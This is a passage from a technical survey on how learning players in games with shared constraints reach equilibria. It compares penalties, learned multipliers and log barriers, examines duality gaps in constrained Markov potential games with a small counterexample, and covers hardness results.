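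With asymmetric weights, a projection keeps the intercepts bounded, and the players converge to an approximate equilibrium whose error is proportional to C. For example, if the two distance weights are 1 and 0.8, C is 0.2. If the variance and squared mean of each player's state, summed over time, are also each at most 1, Plank and Zhang's formula gives α = (1 + 3) × 0.2 = 0.8.

These are equilibria only among policies that ignore the other players' states. A player who wants to stay close to another can learn where the other will be on average, but cannot follow its random movements. The player could usually do better if it could observe the other's state and react to it.

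## Learning to respect limits that players share

Most convergence results so far let each player move freely within its own range. When players share a limit, their combined steps can break it even if each step alone would not, so a learning method needs a way to keep them within it. The choice of method often determines which equilibrium the players reach.

### Keeping one player's action in range

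Suppose an action must lie between 0 and 1, while a policy network outputs any real number u. Applying a sigmoid to u always gives an allowed action but, as in the earlier radio example, never exactly 0 or 1. The sigmoid's slope also shrinks as the action nears either limit, and is only 0.0099 at an action of 0.99.

Clipping replaces u with the nearest number in the range, so the action can reach the ends of the range, but the gradient with respect to u can be zero. If the cost is (a − 0.6)² and u = 1.3, the clipped action a is 1. A small change in u leaves a at 1, so the gradient is zero and the learner never moves towards 0.6.

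Randomising the action restores some of the gradient. Suppose the player draws u from a Gaussian with mean 1.3 and clips each draw. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 16% of the draws land below 1, and the average cost rises with the mean at a rate of 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only 0.1% do, and the rate is 0.001. Policies usually become less random during training, so a mean that drifts out of range can get stuck there. Adding a small penalty on the squared distance between u and the clipped action prevents this by pulling u back towards the range.

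A projected gradient step avoids the problem when the parameter is the action itself, because the projection comes after the step and does not enter the gradient. At w = 1 the slope of the cost is 0.8, so a step of size 0.1 moves the player to 0.92. Projection is harder with a network, because the same weights produce the actions in all states and there is usually no simple set of weights that keeps every action in range.

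These devices do not enforce a shared limit. In the fishing game, if each country's catch is the stock times a sigmoid, no country can take more than the whole stock, but two countries could each try to take 90% of it. Fixed quotas would prevent this, but whoever sets the quotas also chooses the equilibrium. In the shared-capacity game, player 1 wants 1 unit and player 2 wants ½, but their total x + y cannot exceed 1. Quotas of q and 1 − q lead to the equilibrium (q, 1 − q) for any q from ½ to 1.

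### Penalties

Let g = x + y − 1 be the amount by which the players exceed the capacity. A quadratic penalty adds ρ·max(g, 0)² to each player's cost, so the gradient steps become

x ← x − η[2(x − 1) + 2ρ max(g, 0)]

y ← y − η[2(y − ½) + 2ρ max(g, 0)].

The last term penalizes both players equally for exceeding the capacity. They settle where the excess is ½/(1 + 2ρ). A larger ρ brings them closer to (¾, ¼), but they always exceed the capacity slightly. A larger ρ also requires smaller steps, since the updates diverge unless η is below 1/(1 + 2ρ), which is about 0.005 for ρ = 100.

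A penalty proportional to the excess, c·max(g, 0), can enforce the limit exactly. No player's Lagrange multiplier at an equilibrium of the shared-capacity game needs to exceed 1, so with c ≥ 1 all those equilibria remain equilibria of the penalised game. With small steps, gradient play still drifts along the line x + y = 1 towards one of them, (¾, ¼), because its steps keep crossing the line and both players face the same penalty on average.

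### Learned multipliers

A fixed price of ½ per unit would also enforce the limit, but someone would have to know it in advance. A primal-dual method learns the price while the players learn their actions. Each player k keeps a multiplier λₖ and raises it while the total exceeds the capacity:

x ← x − η[2(x − 1) + λ₁]

y ← y − η[2(y − ½) + λ₂]

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + βₖg)

Suppose both multipliers start at zero and player 1's multiplier step β₁ is three times β₂. Every update then changes λ₁ three times as much as λ₂, and if they fall, they reach zero together, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1. As before, λ₁ = 2(1 − x) and λ₂ = 2x − 1 on the line x + y = 1, so any limit satisfies 2(1 − x) = 3(2x − 1). This gives (⅝, ⅜), with multipliers of ¾ and ¼. Equal steps would lead to (¾, ¼). The steps act as the inverse of Rosen's weights, even if the programmer chose them only for speed.

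Starting values also affect where the players end up. If the multiplier steps are small and equal, and the players start at their ideal point (1, ½) with λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0, the multipliers stay 0.4 apart and the players end at (0.65, 0.35).

The players also exceed the limit while they learn. With η = 0.1, multiplier step sizes of 0.06 and 0.02, and both multipliers starting at zero, players who begin at (1, ½) exceed the capacity at every step, and the excess is still about 0.01 after 80 steps.

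A coordinator who keeps one common multiplier removes the dependence on individual steps and starting values. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) treats this coordinator as an extra player in a single-step game with continuous actions, a strongly monotone pseudo-gradient and linear shared limits. The players need no formulas or gradients. In each round, a player tries a random action near its current one, projects it onto its own range, and observes its own cost and the excess over the shared limit.

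The game with the extra player is not strongly monotone, because the coordinator's payoff is linear in the multiplier. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour therefore add a pull towards zero,

λ ← max(0, λ + β(g − ελ)),

and let ε shrink over time. For a fixed ε, the squared distance from the rest point to the variational equilibrium is at most ελ*²/μ, where λ* is an equilibrium price and μ is the constant of strong monotonicity. In the shared-capacity game with ε = 0.1, the rest point is about (0.773, 0.273). The squared distance is 0.001, well within the bound of 0.0125. A quadratic penalty with ρ = 5 gives the same point, so without the shrinking ε the players would permanently exceed the capacity by 0.045.

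If each player observes its cost once per round, the players converge to the variational equilibrium at a rate of nearly t^(−1/4) after t rounds, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. If each observes its cost at two points per round, the rate improves to nearly t^(−1/2), and halving the error takes about 4 times as many rounds.

### Log barriers

A log barrier holds the players back before they reach the limit. Let s = 1 − x − y be the spare capacity. Each player adds −τ log s to its cost, which grows without bound as s shrinks to zero. The updates are

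x ← x − η[2(x − 1) + τ/s]

y ← y − η[2(y − ½) + τ/s].

Both players have the same implied multiplier, τ/s. Setting the slopes to zero gives x = ¾ − s/2 and y = ¼ − s/2, with s² + s/2 = τ. As τ shrinks, the players approach (¾, ¼) from inside the limit, whereas with a quadratic penalty they approach it from outside.

| Method | Rest point | Total used | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 1 | (0.833, 0.333) | 1.167 | 0.333 |
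| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 10 | (0.762, 0.262) | 1.024 | 0.476 |
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 100 | (0.751, 0.251) | 1.002 | 0.498 |
| Log barrier, τ = 0.1 | (0.673, 0.173) | 0.847 | 0.653 |
| Log barrier, τ = 0.01 | (0.740, 0.240) | 0.981 | 0.519 |
| Log barrier, τ = 0.001 | (0.749, 0.249) | 0.998 | 0.502 |

The players' multipliers are equal only because both players use the same τ. If player 1's barrier were three times as strong as player 2's, the players would approach (⅝, ⅜) instead.

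The barrier also limits how much a player can gain by switching to its best response. At the rest point, a player can take at most s more, and each extra unit raises its payoff by at most τ/s, so it can gain at most τ. With several limits, the bound is τ times the number of limits, as long as payoffs and limits are concave in each player's own choice.

Jordan and Kamgarpour turn this into a learning guarantee for single-step potential games with continuous actions. Each player observes the current value of every shared limit and the slopes in its own choice, but not the other players' actions. The theorem makes these assumptions:

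- The payoffs and shared limits are smooth, and concave in each player's own choice.
- Near the boundary, some change of the profile loosens each nearly tight limit at a minimum rate.
- The players start strictly inside all the limits.
- The gradients are exact.

With τ = ε, at least one of the profiles visited within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³ is an ε-equilibrium, but the last one may not be. This guarantee does not depend on the flawed part of the existence theorem, because any profile that maximises the potential is an equilibrium.

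The players take smaller steps near the boundary so that every profile stays allowed. One of two caps on the step size is the smallest slack divided by 2NL², where N is the number of players and L bounds the slopes. In the shared-capacity game L = 2, so the cap is about 0.006 at a slack of 0.1 and 0.0006 at a slack of 0.01. Because the steps are so small, the method needs 1/ε³ of them, while Jordan and Kamgarpour cite 1/ε² for similar games without shared limits.

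The researchers ran two simulations. In the first, two players contribute effort to a common task under the non-convex limit x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15 from the earlier example. In the second, five players each send traffic along one path, and two links have shared capacities of 2.7 and 7. Each player's payoff is 42 per unit of flow minus a penalty for congestion on the links it uses. In both games, every profile stayed within the limits and the players converged to an approximate equilibrium. Each player chooses only one number and has a concave payoff, so the researchers could compute the best-response gap by solving each player's problem directly.

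### When no price leads to the best allowed policies

Constrained Markov potential games add shared budgets on expected total costs to Markov potential games. The learning results for them assume finitely many states and actions. As before, the allowed policies that maximise the potential Φ form an equilibrium. A natural way to find them is to put a price λ on the cost and maximise the Lagrangian

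L(π, λ) = Φ(π) + λ(d − C(π)),

where C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the budget. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that for any fixed λ the players face an ordinary Markov potential game in which each reward is reduced by λ times the cost. Methods for games without budgets therefore apply.

But there may be no value of λ at which the best allowed policies maximise L. For every λ, the maximum of L over all policies is at least the maximum of Φ within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between these two maxima at the λ that makes it smallest. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent with a general class of policies, and approximately zero for sufficiently rich parametric classes. Alatur and colleagues prove that the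 gap can be positive with several agents, even if they all have the same reward.

A small game shows why. Two players each choose A or B once and receive the same reward: 1 if both choose A, ½ if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing A also incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost may be at most ½. One person who controlled both actions could toss a coin between "both A" and "both B", for an expected reward of ¾ within the limit. Players who randomize independently cannot do this. If they choose A with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is pq + ½(1 − p)(1 − q) and their expected cost is pq. Their best choice within the limit is p = q ≈ 0.71, which gives an expected reward of about 0.54.

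With a multiplier of λ, "both A" is worth 1 − λ and "both B" is worth ½. When λ is below ½, the players therefore prefer "both A", which exceeds the budget, and when λ is above ½ they prefer "both B", which leaves the budget unused. No value of λ makes p = q ≈ 0.71 the best choice. The smallest value that the Lagrangian's maximum takes as λ varies is ¾, so the duality gap is about 0.21.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) uses a minimax theorem to prove that the gap is zero for cooperating agents who only partially observe the state. The theorem requires the set of policies to be convex and compact. In the game with A and B, the gap can be zero only if the players are allowed to toss a shared coin.

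Even when the duality gap is zero, a penalty may not keep players within the limit. Suppose a single player chooses a between 0 and 1, earns a, and must keep a ≤ ½. A penalty of 1 per unit of a cancels the reward, so every a is equally good, including those above ½. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur et al., 2023) makes the same point for potential games in an appendix to its longer version.

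Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) nevertheless propose a primal-dual method in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*. They state that the gap is zero if each player can bring the cost below the budget by a fixed margin, whatever the others do. Either player in the game with A and B can reduce the cost to zero by choosing B, so the game meets this condition and the theorem is false as stated. The proof treats the outcome distributions that independent policies can produce as a convex set.

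In each round, Feng and colleagues' method finds an approximate equilibrium at the current Lagrange multiplier, then adjusts the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost. It outputs the policies from a randomly chosen round. They state that the expected violation falls to order ε + 1/√T after T rounds, where ε is the accuracy of each equilibrium. In the game with A and B, however, if the players always find the best equilibrium at the current multiplier, the multiplier hovers around ½ and both players choose A in about half the rounds, which exceeds the budget by ½. The expected violation therefore stays near ¼ however long they train, and only the average cost over all rounds approaches the budget.

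The proof is in error because it uses different comparison prices for rounds that break the budget and rounds that don't, when it needs one price for all rounds.

### Taking turns and switching gradients

Alatur and colleagues avoid a common price by having the agents take turns:

1. Start from policies that respect the budget.
2. Let every agent compute a nearly best allowed reply to the others' current policies. This is a single-agent problem, so multipliers work.
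3. Let only the agent with the largest gain switch to its new policy.
4. Stop when no agent's reply gains more than ε/2.

Each switch raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per game and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most nH, so the agents need at most 2nH/ε switches. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 240 switches. If the agents must also learn how the environment behaves, the number of samples they need grows with 1/ε³ when a simulator can start in any state, and with 1/ε⁵ when they can learn only from actual play and must stay within the budget throughout.

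In one test, two agents crossed a 4 × 4 grid in six steps, under a limit of 0.1 expected collisions. Over 20 runs, the agents' possible gains fell to zero and the collision rate rose from 0 to near that limit. One solution of the dual problem had the agents collide every time. In a second test, eight agents played a two-step congestion game, and their possible gains also fell to zero.

The order of turns can select a very unequal equilibrium. In the shared-capacity game, starting from (0, 0), player 1 can save 1 and player 2 can save only ¼, so player 1 moves first. It takes all the capacity, and the process stops at (1, 0).

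Jordan and colleagues let all the agents learn at once in constrained Markov potential games. In each round, the agents solve a modified problem in which both the potential and the cost include a penalty for moving away from the current policies, which makes both functions strongly convex. Each agent follows the gradient of its own reward while the estimated cost is within a tolerance, and otherwise follows the gradient that reduces the shared cost. If the players of the shared-capacity game switched gradients this way with small steps, they would spend about a third of their steps reducing the total. On average, this works like a common price of ½ and leads them to (¾, ¼).

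With exact gradients, the method reaches an ε-equilibrium at some point within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. With sampled play, it needs about 1/ε⁷ samples, not the 1/ε⁵ that Feng and colleagues attribute to it. The agents must start strictly within the budget, and each modified problem must leave some minimum room below the limit. The agents must also all observe the same cost and select the same intermediate policies at the end of each round, which requires a shared random number. The policies may exceed the budget during a round.

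### Distributed multipliers with parametric policies

Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, train parametric policies without a coordinator. Their agents cooperate to minimise an average cost in games with finitely many states and actions. Each agent observes everyone's actions but only its own costs, and keeps its own estimate of each multiplier. At every iteration, it averages this estimate with those of its neighbours in a communication network, then adjusts it according to its own constraint cost. It also takes a policy-gradient step, which is larger than the multiplier step so that the policies adapt faster than the multipliers.

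Averaging the multipliers changes which equilibrium the players reach, because repeated averaging leaves the multipliers unchanged only if they are equal. In the shared-capacity game with multiplier steps in the ratio 3 to 1, averaging would take the players to (¾, ¼) instead of (⅝, ⅜).

Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the agents' multipliers converge to common values and that the policies converge to a rest point. That point need not be the best solution, even within the class. The proof assumes that, for any multipliers, the policies converge to a unique point that varies continuously with the multipliers. The game with A and B violates this assumption, since for any multiplier below 1 gradient learning can converge to either "both A" or "both B".

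The paper also states, correctly, that the limit satisfies the constraints if the multipliers end strictly inside their permitted range. But its description of the limit would require every agent's own constraint cost to equal the bound, which is impossible in the paper's experiment, where one agent's constraint cost is always zero and the bound is 0.75. The proof drops the terms from averaging because each one shrinks to zero, but their sum over time does not. These terms cancel when we add up the agents' updates, and the correct condition is that the agents' average constraint cost equals the bound, so the limit satisfies the constraints.

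They also bound how far the result can be from the best allowed policies of any kind. For one constraint, the bound is

λ_max + (1 + λ_max)(κ Σₙ εₙ + ε̄) + Δ.

Here εₙ measures how closely agent n's policy class can match any policy, κ measures how slowly the game settles into its long-run behaviour, ε̄ measures the distance between the learned policies and the best ones in the class, and Δ is the duality gap. The largest multiplier considered, λ_max, is (1 + Δ)/δ, where δ is the margin by which some policy can stay below the limit. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so δ is at most 1 and λ_max is at least 1. The bound is therefore at least 1 even if the class contains every policy, and no two average costs can differ by more than 1.

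In the experiment, five producers sold into one market and had to keep its average price below a ceiling. The market had ten states, each producer chose among ten output levels, and each policy had ten parameters. The multipliers converged to a common value, and the constraint violation stayed near zero while the cost fell.

### Hardness results

Log barriers and turn-taking must start from an allowed profile, which can be NP-hard to find. No known method solves every NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Witsenhausen that finding an allowed profile is NP-hard even for two players with bilinear limits, which are linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

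Suppose the reward from the game with A and B, pq + ½(1 − p)(1 − q), must be at least 0.9. At p = q = 0 the reward is ½, and neither player can raise it alone, although (1, 1) is allowed. With one number per player, checking four corners is enough to find an allowed point, but if each player chooses n numbers between 0 and 1, each player's range has 2ⁿ corners.

Efficient methods exist for zero-sum games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own choice, provided the players share no limits. Jordan and Kamgarpour report that these games become intractable with shared limits, called coupling constraints, citing Daskalakis and colleagues (2021) and Bernasconi and colleagues (2024).

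This hardness cannot apply when all players share one convex allowed set, because the variational inequality is then monotone and the first-order methods described earlier solve it efficiently. The hard cases must involve limits that differ between players or allowed sets that are not convex. With separate limits, even a zero-sum game with linear payoffs can have no equilibrium, as the earlier unit-square game shows. Player 1 maximises x and player 2 minimises y in that game, so giving player 1 a payoff of x + y and player 2 the negative of it makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best replies.

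Even without coupling constraints, approximating an equilibrium of a general finite game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that players can find it quickly. This is why the learning guarantees above assume a potential, strong monotonicity or a common objective.

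Alatur and colleagues describe two cases in which agents can find a starting point that satisfies the constraints. In the first, the agents share a single limit on expected cost and can act as one decision-maker to minimise that cost. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, so it can be split into one policy per agent. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and eight agents with four actions each have 65,536. The second case, which is easier to scale, is when each agent controls only its own state and the shared cost is a sum of individual costs. Each agent can then minimise its own part separately.
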